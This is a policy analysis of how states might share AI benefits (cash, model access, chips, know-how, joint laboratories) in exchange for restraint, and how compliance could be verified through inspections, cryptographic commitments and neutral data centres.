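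Expulsion is a weaker threat for models than for chips. O'Keefe noted in 2024 that the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. But a state that loses access to American models can now download Chinese ones that are only months behind. O'Keefe acknowledges that the plan works best if private companies build most frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that sees AI as vital to its security may regulate its own companies leniently.

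### Benefits in a halt to superintelligence

A more drastic proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last decades. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. They would also restrict research into better training methods and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

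Scher and colleagues suggest attracting other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. MIRI adds technical help and cost-sharing for lower-income countries, and expects the founding members to pay for most of the early monitoring. Members could keep using existing models, and the coalition could make exceptions for safe work in areas such as medicine and self-driving cars.

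If Senegal were a member and had the 500 chips from the earlier example, it would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for any training run longer than about 14 hours, at the speed assumed there. No ordinary run could last longer than 58 days. Senegal could still use the chips to run 62 copies of DeepSeek v3, which would be more useful to most of its citizens than a new model.

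States that stayed outside the coalition would lose access to advanced chips, and members might ban imports of their AI services. A state that moved towards superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of its hardware. A member that left would have to help dismantle its dangerous capacity over 12 months and would remain subject to the same measures. Much of what the coalition offers members is therefore permission to keep using technology that it denies to other states.

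### How a condition turns a gift into regulation

Suppose the United States promises Brazil €500 million a year. If the promise is unconditional, only the payment needs checking, which is easy. If Brazil must also refrain from training any model above 10^24 operations, American officials need to know what is happening in Brazilian data centres, including any that Brazil has not declared. In Harack and colleagues' terms, the agreement is then a form of regulation as well as benefit sharing. It is as hard to verify as a training limit with no money attached, which states cannot yet do.

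Some conditions are easier to check because they require the receiver to do something visible. For example, Brazil could pass a law on reporting AI accidents, admit inspectors to its largest data centres, or adopt export controls. The sender could pay €200 million for such steps and keep the other €300 million to pay for a limit on training once monitoring improves. However, the sender risks paying for a law that nobody enforces.

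Someone also has to decide whether the receiver has broken its promise. If American officials decide alone, they can stop the payments whenever relations with Brazil worsen. An independent panel would protect Brazil better, especially if a neutral bank held disputed payments until the panel decided.

Paying countries to stop their AI programmes can also encourage countries to start or expand them. If the United States paid only countries with large programmes, a government with a small one would have a reason to expand it before negotiations began. The offer could instead depend on the size of each programme on a past date. Forethought's plan avoids the problem by including every country that does not train frontier models, but it pays many that would never have trained one.

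### When sharing benefits means sharing power

Power sharing is sharing that noticeably changes the balance of power between sender and receiver. A state may demand it in return for giving up an important AI programme, because ordinary benefits would leave the state weaker than before. States could disagree about how large a change counts as noticeable.

**Irrevocable cash.** A payment of €500 million would barely change Brazil's power relative to the United States, but a permanent right to €200 billion a year could change it considerably, because Brazil could spend the money on chips or its armed forces and the United States could not stop paying. The definition also leaves out other countries. An extra €5 billion a year could transform a small state's army and alarm its neighbours without affecting American power.

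Unmonitored access to an old model that translates documents is an ordinary benefit, but if the model is one of the strongest at breaking into computer networks, the receiver could use it against the sender without the sender noticing. Monitoring greatly reduces this threat, though it requires the receiver to let a foreign company or government see what it is doing.

A vote over deployment gives the receiver no new technology, but it can limit what the sender does with its own. Each founder in Forethought's plan has modest power because it needs three others to block a release. A single-state veto would be a much larger concession. The right to suggest safety tests gives the receiver hardly any power if the sender can ignore the results.

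### Why a state may refuse benefits that the sender can withdraw

Suppose Brazil had a serious frontier programme and closed it in exchange for €5 billion a year and API access to the best American models. Its engineers would find other jobs, and its chips would be out of date within a few years. The United States could withdraw both benefits quickly, while Brazil might need years to rebuild the programme.

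Even a leader that negotiates honestly may later lose its reason to pay. Stafford and Trager (2022) explain why in *The IAEA Solution*, using a mathematical model of two states in a technology race. The leader pays its rival not to compete, but once the leader is far enough ahead, the rival is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The rival foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. A single large payment in advance also fails, because the rival can take the money and race anyway. So cash, the easiest benefit to verify, may be a poor way to buy restraint from a serious competitor.

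Stafford and Trager find that sharing knowledge can work where payments fail. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research. Because the laggard's knowledge keeps growing, it can return to the race if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a lasting reason to comply. The deal can hold even if neither side can observe the other perfectly. But when the prize for winning is very large, the deal works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too wide nor too narrow. If the laggard is too far behind, the leader doesn't need a deal.

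In an extreme case, advanced AI might make the leading country so powerful that nobody could punish it for breaking a promise. If the United States asked China to stop its most advanced work, China might fear this outcome and regard any number of API accounts as worthless. It might even prefer to attack American data centres before the United States got that far ahead. Real power over the American project, such as a veto or a copy of the model weights, would reassure China more, but the United States would be least willing to give it.

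Smaller steps reduce the risk to both sides. Brazil could suspend its programme without dismantling it and receive a payment for every three months of verified restraint, which it would keep whatever happened later. The payer would then risk one quarter's payment, and Brazil would risk one quarter's delay. MIRI suggests paying former AI developers to do safer research, which could also keep a country's engineers at home. None of this helps if a government wants the programme for its own sake. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses work that treats prestige as an important motive in the American and Soviet space race, and a foreign subsidy can't give a government the prestige of building its own AI.

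### Whether sharing makes a race safer

The main safety argument for sharing benefits is that states take fewer risks if losing the AI race would not be a disaster for them. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a leading state could promise other states useful technology and part of its financial windfall. States that believed the promise might gain more by investing less in AI and accepting the benefits than by competing in a race they might lose.

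But they also warn that sharing technology can draw a lagging state into the race, citing a model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). In this model, two states race to be first to use a technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage. Each state's knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, so the laggard may catch up. In every period, a state can wait or use the technology, and if it uses it, it can choose a more powerful version. That makes the state more likely to win, but also makes a disaster that harms both states more likely. The model also includes enmity, meaning how much each state dreads the other's victory.

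A simplified example with invented numbers shows the laggard's choices. A disaster would do it 100 points of harm. The careful version of the technology has a 5% chance of causing one, and the reckless version has a 20% chance, so their expected harms are 5 and 20 points. Winning instead of losing is worth 20 points against a moderate rival and 80 against a bitter enemy. Waiting scores zero. The example leaves out the leader's own risks and response.

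| Laggard's position | Chance of winning with careful version | Chance of winning with reckless version | Best choice against a moderate rival | Best choice against a bitter enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 1% | 5% | Wait | Wait |
| Some way behind | 5% | 35% | Wait | Reckless version |
| Level | 50% | 60% | Careful version | Careful version |

For a state some way behind a bitter enemy, the reckless version scores 0.35 × 80 − 20 = 8 points and the careful version scores 0.05 × 80 − 5 = −1, so the state chooses the reckless version. If it were level with its enemy, it would already have a good chance of winning and would choose the careful version.

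If the leader shared enough technology to move a bitter enemy from far behind to some way behind, the chance that the enemy causes a disaster would rise from zero to 20%. Sharing enough to bring the two states level would raise it to only 5%, but few governments would do that for an enemy. With a moderate rival, bringing the laggard level would raise the risk from zero to 5%, because a state that would have waited would now join the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches the same general conclusion, that a closer race can be safer or more dangerous depending on how hostile the states are and how capable the laggard is.

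Sharing the proceeds works differently because it reduces what the laggard would lose by not winning. If a believable promise cut the stakes in the bitter race from 80 points to 50, the reckless version would score 0.35 × 50 − 20 = −2.5, and the laggard some way behind would wait. If the laggard didn't believe the promise, the stakes would stay at 80. The calming argument is therefore strongest for money and security guarantees, while the warning applies mainly to chips and knowledge. These categories overlap in practice, since a state can buy chips with money.

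Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can sometimes increase risk. In the example, two evenly matched moderate rivals would both choose the careful version. If shared research reduced the risk of the reckless version from 20% to 6%, that version would score 0.6 × 20 − 6 = 6 points, one more than the careful version. Each state would switch, raising its risk of causing a disaster from 5% to 6%. Further safety improvements would then reduce that risk. Between bitter enemies, who may already be using the reckless version, safety research is more likely to help from the start.

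Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people take risks. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. This fits the middle row of the table, but governments have advisers, voters and much more to lose than players in an experiment.

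### What happened when states shared nuclear technology

The closest precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and agree to inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information".

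About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine not to develop or keep them. They accept that other factors also helped, including nuclear powers' protection of their allies, so the low number is not a measure of how much the assistance achieved.

Some research suggests that the assistance also made weapons easier to build. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) is a statistical study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann found that countries that received help were more likely to begin weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, increased the likelihood.

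In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow separated International Atomic Energy Agency aid for the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and reprocessing reactor fuel, from the agency's other technical aid. They found that countries that received fuel-cycle aid were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Aid was not assigned at random, however, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help. Statistical controls for security threats and wealth reduce this problem but cannot remove it.

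Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), used statistics and historical cases to compare countries with and without nuclear energy programmes. He found that those with programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or obtain weapons. Such programmes add technical skill, but they attract foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons project easier to discover. A country that depends on foreign fuel and equipment also has more to lose from sanctions. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, in *Supply to Deny* (2020), argues that American nuclear assistance encouraged countries to join the NPT and accept its obligations. This benefit is easy to miss in studies that count only weapons programmes.

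These findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. A cooperation agreement may be only a training course, while an energy programme usually means large, visible plants and years of dependence on suppliers. Assistance can make a bomb technically easier to build while also making it more politically damaging to pursue.

Fuhrmann's concern applies strongly to AI chips. A country with a power reactor still needs other facilities to make material for a bomb, but the same chips that train a medical model can later train a dangerous one. Brown and Kaplow's distinction suggests sharing finished applications more freely than training methods, much as a sender might be more willing to supply radiotherapy machines than reprocessing technology. Miller's reassurance applies only where the sender can monitor how the receiver uses the benefit and can withdraw it, which is possible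 with a supervised computing centre but not with downloaded model weights.

AI chips also have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, as O'Keefe points out, so denying them to a country does more economic damage. The acceptable rate of failure may also be lower for AI. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and North Korea left it. The treaty survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues fear that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so a record that looks good for nuclear weapons would not be good enough for them.

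### Conditions as coercion

Many receiving states fear the dependence that, in Miller's account, makes sanctions effective. Dennis and colleagues warn that once a country relies on a foreign model, the supplier could threaten to cut off access unless that country's government changes an unrelated policy. A leading state could also restrict a technology that markets would have spread anyway, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. For example, if the United States offered to ease its November 2026 licence rule for Brazil in exchange for limits on Brazilian research, Brazil would be accepting those limits to regain access it had in October.

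Wiaterek and Snoeij see AI benefit sharing, like foreign aid, as a form of competition for influence in which poorer countries feel pressure to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. They worry that designing benefit sharing around American interests might produce quick agreements but concentrate power further. Monitoring can cause a similar problem, because if shared chips report every job to a foreign authority, the receiving country gets computing capacity but loses some of the independence it wanted the chips for.

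One argument for safety conditions is that they also protect the receiver. Dennis and colleagues note that misuse of AI can cross borders and may do more harm in poorer countries, which have fewer resources to respond. This is a good reason for a rule against helping people make biological weapons, but it does not justify making a country buy all its cloud computing from the sender's companies.

Another reply is that receiving states can bargain. O'Keefe wants them to help write the agreement from the beginning, and Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could use its huge market to demand better terms for itself and others. Competition between the United States and China also gives countries an alternative if one side asks too much. These arguments apply more to India than to Malawi, whose market no large supplier needs. Small countries would probably have to negotiate as a group.

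It also matters whether the country offering benefits accepts the rules it asks others to follow. Under the NPT, five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons while other members gave up the right to acquire them. Dennis and colleagues describe the resulting inequality as increasingly contentious. Chips for Peace would regulate American developers as well as foreign ones, and MIRI's agreement would stop American and Chinese work on superintelligence too. But MIRI's agreement would also give the United States and China each a veto over the coalition's technical body, and outsiders could face sanctions or sabotage. Supporters can defend these terms if they are right that one reckless project endangers everyone, but a government that doubts the danger would have good reason to call them coercion.

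### Official proposals in 2026

Governments already attach conditions to AI benefits. The conditions in the American chip deal with Qatar mainly protect the chips from diversion, and the public announcement includes no requirement that Qatar give up developing its own AI.

Britain has proposed a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact, for its presidency of the G20 in 2027. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to accept that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would call for human intervention, incident reports and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). It would also cover beneficial use of AI, and so combine benefits with oversight. But a principle of beneficial use is much weaker than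 a promise to give poorer members computing time or money if they comply.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China to take part. Those two countries also control most of the benefits that other G20 members might want. If they joined, India or Indonesia could ask for guaranteed access to models or computing power in return for admitting independent inspectors. Without them, Britain could offer training and some money but could not promise continued access to the strongest American or Chinese models.

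## What each kind of agreement needs verified

If India admitted inspectors in return for guaranteed access to models, both sides would first have to agree on what the inspectors should check. Verification detects and deters violations. Harack and colleagues add that it lets a state show that it is keeping its promises. This matters for sharing because a sender that cannot tell careful receivers from careless ones may refuse to supply either.

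### Delivery, misuse and secrets

Proving that something happened is usually easier than proving that it never did. If Japan promises Peru 2,000 chips, Peru can count them. But if Peru promises never to use them for weapons research, Japan can't confirm this by checking a thousand computing jobs and finding them harmless, because another job could still be weapons research.

Inspectors can narrow this gap but not close it. They can ask Peru to declare its data centres and what each one does, which gives them definite claims to check. They can then look for undeclared sites, such as a warehouse that uses as much electricity as a small town. If Peru can also account for 95% of the time on the chips inspectors know about, a hidden project can use at most the remaining 5%, plus any chips they don't know about.

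Inspections can also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use information about his security services to attack him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, in part because inspectors would have to inspect civilian biotechnology companies and might learn their trade secrets. A hospital that analyses patient records on donated chips has a similar reason to keep inspectors out, because they might see those records.

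Better equipment can ease this conflict. Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. It depended on equipment that could show whether missiles leaving a Soviet facility complied with the treaty, and work on that equipment began years before the two governments signed.

How much proof a state needs depends on how badly a violation could harm it. Governments took decades to agree on a ban on chemical weapons because they wanted to solve the verification problem first. They accepted the ban on biological weapons without a way to verify it, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Similarly, Japan might accept a yearly report on a crop-disease model in Peru, but want near certainty that a rival had stopped work on superintelligence.

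No inspection can show that a sender will go on sharing, as the sudden suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 made clear.

### What states can verify now

Harack and colleagues rate an example from each of their five agreement families, first as things stood in July 2025 and then after five years of serious effort:

- Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or sharing chips: "yes, with political limitations" at both dates.
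- Pooling resources for an international goal: yes at both dates.
- Detecting and responding to emergencies in AI computing: no at first, then maybe.
- Regulating computations in data centres: no at first, then yes.
- Regulating AI-enabled weapons: very limited at first, then limited.

"Political limitations" means that the sending state has to find the risk of misuse tolerable. Japan, for example, can confirm that Peru received its chips and still has them, but it also has to decide whether to accept the risk that somebody misuses them. Another sender could decide differently about the same chips. The rating stays the same after five years because Harack and colleagues expect better tools to reduce that risk only slightly.

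They also make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread the training of a large model over distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors have to watch small sites too.
- Training methods may improve quickly, so the same chips can produce much more capable models.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

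The assumptions about secrecy are too pessimistic for much benefit sharing. A Peruvian university that trains weather models could let inspectors read its logs, which an army would not do. But the ratings rest on optimistic politics, because the five-year timeline assumes that governments make a serious effort. The rating for chips is also of little use for judging cash, although both belong to the same family.

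### Checking a computation without revealing it

The hardest task is to establish what a computer has been doing without exposing its data. Suppose Japan sends chips to Peru on the condition that nobody uses them to design weapons, and Peru does not want Japan to see its work. The scheme that Harack and colleagues propose would go roughly as follows:

1. Engineers from both countries inspect the Peruvian data centre and record every chip and connection. They add seals and sensors that can detect tampering but cannot read the computations.
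2. They make sure that data can enter or leave only through equipment that both sides have checked.
3. As the chips work, the equipment calculates cryptographic commitments for the data, code and models, and sends them to Japan. These work like the codes for the drones' flight logs and do not reveal the files.
4. Later, Peru sends the encrypted files to a data centre in a neutral country, and Japan sends its tests there.
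5. The neutral data centre recalculates the codes. If they match the ones Japan already holds, the files are the ones that the chips used.
6. The data centre runs Japan's tests on the files, for example a search of the training data for weapons designs. Both countries learn the result, and the data centre deletes the files.

Peru cannot alter its records before the check, because Japan already has the codes. The neutral location protects both sides. If the tests ran in Japan, Peru would fear for its files, and if they ran in Peru, Japan would fear that Peru could copy the tests and learn how to pass them. Using several neutral data centres in different countries would also prevent any one host from demanding favours by threatening to close its centre.

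There are two ways to produce the codes in step 3. One is to use confidential computing, which some leading chips already offer and which lets two parties run a calculation on private data and see only the result. The other is to add new equipment to the network that makes codes for all the traffic. States could use both at once, so that a cheater would have to defeat two independent systems.

The scheme can test only rules that a computer can apply. A computer can check a limit of 10^24 operations, but a person would have to decide whether a ban on weapons research covers a study of explosives for mining. Models that use the internet as they work are also a problem, because they can exchange data with systems that nobody has inspected. If the test results are unclear, a person may have to read the files. In the most sensitive cases, Harack and colleagues imagine assessors living and working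 in isolation for years afterwards, which they consider unworkable in most situations.

### What nobody has built

There is no neutral data centre that rival states have inspected together, although encryption, seals, cameras and confidential computing all exist. Harack and colleagues call the feasibility of such a data centre a major crux for AI verification.

Estimates of the time needed vary. Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce the network equipment in as little as several months, while new functions inside AI chips would take several years to spread. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research first, and they doubt that the confidential computing in existing chips can withstand a well-resourced state. They suggest that inspectors with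 enough access to data centres can often substitute for the missing technology, and that interviews and whistleblower protections would help check many kinds of promise. Relying on inspectors would let an agreement start earlier, but the receiving state would have to accept more intrusion.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) also set out a plan for verifying rules on large-scale AI, which included monitoring a data centre's cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a design for a device to do this. The device would sit between the data centre and the outside world, make codes for all the data that passes through, and send only the codes to the inspecting state.

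Each country would worry that the other secretly controlled the device, so Cankaya and colleagues avoid any processor that both have to trust. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives Peru a copy of whatever goes to Japan, so Peru can see that only codes leave the building. The device also overwrites parts of the traffic that could hide a message, using random numbers that both countries contribute to. Japan could check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If Peru had misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 would give Japan a 96% chance of finding at least one false one.

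Nobody has yet built the device, though Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The main unsolved problem is that a language model can word an answer in many ways, so a cheat can hide information in the choice of words. Even with the best current checks, a cheat could still leak about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 busy chips could leak a terabyte, roughly the size of a large model, in under three days. A centre with 2,000 chips would need about 230 days, so the leak is a much smaller problem for most shared facilities than for the largest American ones.

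Software that produces exactly the same answer every time would remove most of this freedom. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek published tools for this in 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed.

### Limits on training

A limit on training is a rule about computation, so states could use the same scheme to check it. Before training starts, inspectors can examine the plan and then release a licence that unlocks the chips. Checks during training might catch a dangerous ability as it emerges, but the tests have to be fast and automatic. Checks after training can be far more thorough, although by then the forbidden model already exists.

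A cruder method reveals less about the receiver's work, because inspectors would only have to check how the chips are wired together. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the data that groups would need to exchange in a large training run.

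The method works better for high limits than for low ones. At the speed assumed earlier for the H200, one group of 128 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about 226 days, so it could break a limit at that level on its own. It would need more than 12 years to perform as many operations as estimated for GPT-4.

Neither method does much about fine-tuning, which needs little computing power. Harack and colleagues consider fine-tuning nearly impossible to govern fully once a model's weights have spread widely. A country that accepted a strict limit on training could still download a strong open model and fine-tune it.

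### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

These schemes depend on cryptography, and AI has recently found faults in some of it. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that researchers at each company had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their own systems to such methods by mid-2027.

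The companies did not discuss treaties, so what follows is inference. A verification scheme uses cryptography to make commitments, to let chips sign messages, and to encrypt files on their way to the neutral data centre. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common methods for signing messages and exchanging keys, is affected. If Prince is right, the signatures may not be safe, but the commitments probably are, because they normally use hash functions, which work differently.

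Someone who could forge a chip's signature could pass off an ordinary computer as one of the chips in Peru, use it to answer a location check, and sign for computations that never took place. The commitments would still match the files, but Japan could no longer be sure which machine had made the commitments. The design from Cankaya and colleagues seems less exposed to forgery because it relies partly on the physics of optical fibre.

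Someone could also record the encrypted files now and decrypt them later. Peru could reduce this risk by sending them on a physical drive in a guarded case.

The remedy is fairly simple for equipment that has not been built yet. Harack and colleagues already expected verification schemes to switch to post-quantum methods, with a loss of performance that is minor compared with the scale of the AI systems. They also suggest making each commitment with several hash functions, so that the record stays reliable if one function is broken. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that being able to change algorithms now matters more than faith in any one of them. A treaty should therefore let its technical body replace an algorithm without a new round of ratification. Chips already in use are harder to fix, because an owner may be unable to replace a secret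 key or a signing method built into the hardware.

The discovery could also make verification harder to negotiate. The US government knows which algorithms are weak, and most other governments presumably do not. If the US asked another country to accept a verification scheme, that country might reasonably suspect that American agencies could forge the records. An open design that used only post-quantum methods would be easier to accept.

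### The options side by side

The table below lists what each side would have to prove under each option. The evidence column includes only methods that states could use today.

| Option | What the sender proves | What the receiver proves | Available evidence | What stays unprovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cash payment | It paid the full sum | Nothing, unless the money has conditions | Bank records | That it will pay next year |
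| Cash linked to AI profits | It calculated the sum correctly | Nothing, unless the money has conditions | Audited worldwide accounts | Which profits came from AI, in a company with other business |
| API access | It serves the promised model and does not copy data | It does not resell or misuse access | Regular test questions, login records | That nobody copied data, and that access will continue |
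| Confidential model transfer | This is the promised model | It guards the weights | Performance tests, security inspections | That no copy has escaped |
| Published weights | Nothing, unless it wants credit | Nothing | The public download | That the next version will be open |
| Shipped chips | It sent the agreed number, without tampering | It keeps the chips and does not misuse them | Serial numbers, site visits | That the chips have no hidden functions and did only harmless work |
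| Remote computing | It supplies the agreed speed and privacy | It keeps out forbidden users | Timed calculations, customer records | That nobody copied data, and that the service will continue |
| Know-how | The information is genuine and complete | It does not pass the information on | Repeated experiments, interviews | That the sender withheld nothing and nobody talked |
| Training courses | It taught the agreed skills | Graduates protect any secrets | Attendance lists, practical examinations | What graduates tell others |
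| Machines on loan | They do the agreed work and do not spy | It protects the machines | Work logs, tests of radio signals | That they have no hidden functions, and that they will stay |
| Machines given away | It has no secret means of control | It does not resell or convert them | Serial numbers, depot inspections | That they have no hidden functions, and how they behave between inspections |
| Joint project | Each member delivers its contribution | Each member uses the results as agreed | Shared accounts, logs and staff | That nobody leaks the results, and that members will stay |
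| Any benefit with a limit on training | It delivers the benefit | Nobody in the country exceeds the limit | Chip counts and inspections of declared sites | That no undeclared chips exist |

### One agreement with five benefits

Real agreements would probably combine several of these options. Suppose Japan makes Peru the following offer for five years, and the United States has licensed the chips:

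- €40 million a year in cash, without conditions;
- API access to a named model, with 300 billion tokens a year for clinics and schools;
- 2,000 chips for a university data centre in Lima;
- 60 robots that repair bridges, which Peru may keep;
- a joint earthquake laboratory in Lima, with 30 scientists from each country and 400 more chips.

Peru promises not to resell anything and not to use the chips or robots for military purposes.

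Most of this is easy to check. A bank statement would confirm the cash payment, weekly test questions would reveal a crude downgrade of the model, and inspectors can read serial numbers on chips and robots. Peru's promise about how it uses the 2,000 chips needs the strictest check. Even a server of eight chips could run an open model altered for military planning, using only 0.4% of the chips' total time. To rule that out, Japan would have to account for nearly everything the chips did, which requires the scheme that nobody has built. If Japan can tolerate the risk, it can rely on site visits and the university's own records, and the agreement can start now.

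Suppose Japan insists on the full scheme and waits for it. That one check would then cover some of the other promises:

If the laboratory's 400 chips are in the same building, the same engineers can inspect them and the same equipment can record their traffic. Japanese scientists also work there, so Japan needs less additional proof.

**API access.** If Peru used the inspected chips to distil the model, Japan could test the training data for the model's answers. But these tests would not reveal whether a clinic had sold its login. Verifying Japan's promise not to copy patient records requires similar equipment in Japan's own data centre, inspected by Peru. Peru might find inspections easier to accept if Japan were inspected too.

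Checking the chips provides no information about the cash and very little about the robots. An inspector could visit the data centre and the robots' depot on the same trip, but would have to inspect each separately.

Suppose Japan replaces the 2,000 chips with their value in cash. At €30,000 a chip, that is €60 million, or €12 million a year, which raises the annual payment to €52 million. Japan no longer needs to know what the university computes, and the laboratory's remaining chips are under joint management. The hardest promise to verify is now Japan's promise that nobody copies the data Peru sends through the API, so the heaviest burden of proof has moved from the receiver to the sender. If Peru later bought chips with the money, the seller's government might set conditions, but this agreement would not have to enforce them.

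Suppose instead that the chips stay in the agreement and Peru also promises not to train any model with more than 10^24 operations. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre records its work and inspectors check that the unexplained chip time is too short for a violation. The 2,400 chips supply about 21 million chip-hours a year. At the speed assumed earlier, 10^24 operations take about 694,000 chip-hours, or 3.3% of that supply. Peru would have to account for about 97% of its chip-hours to show that it had not broken the limit that year. If the limit were 2 × 10^25 operations, the estimate for training GPT-4, it would have to account for only about a third.

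The limit applies to Peru as a whole, not just to Japan's gifts, so inspectors would have to count chips that Peruvian companies bought themselves, computing time they rented abroad, and any chips they had failed to declare. As with the payment to Brazil, sending only cash would not make this check easier.

### Whether the two ways of sorting match

The example shows that the type of benefit does not determine which checks an agreement needs. Harack and colleagues class the robots with cash, but the robots need the same serial numbers, site visits and ban on resale as the chips. API access and remote computing are different types of benefit, but in both the sender keeps the hardware and has to show that it does not misuse the receiver's data.

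Who holds the benefit after delivery is a better guide to which checks an agreement needs. If the sender keeps control, as with an API or a robot on loan, the receiver mainly needs proof of quality and privacy. If the receiver takes possession of chips, confidential weights or robots, the sender mainly needs proof that they have not ended up elsewhere. Under joint control, both sides can observe directly. Unconditional cash and published weights need almost no checks after delivery. A limit on training needs its own verification system, whatever benefit accompanies it.

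The type of benefit still matters to recipients. A clinic in Lima needs to know whether it will get money or an AI medical assistant, but not that a rented chip and an API need similar audits. Negotiators could list benefits by type in the main text and group the inspection rules in an annex by who holds each item. One procedure for registering goods and reporting losses could then cover both chips and robots held by recipients.
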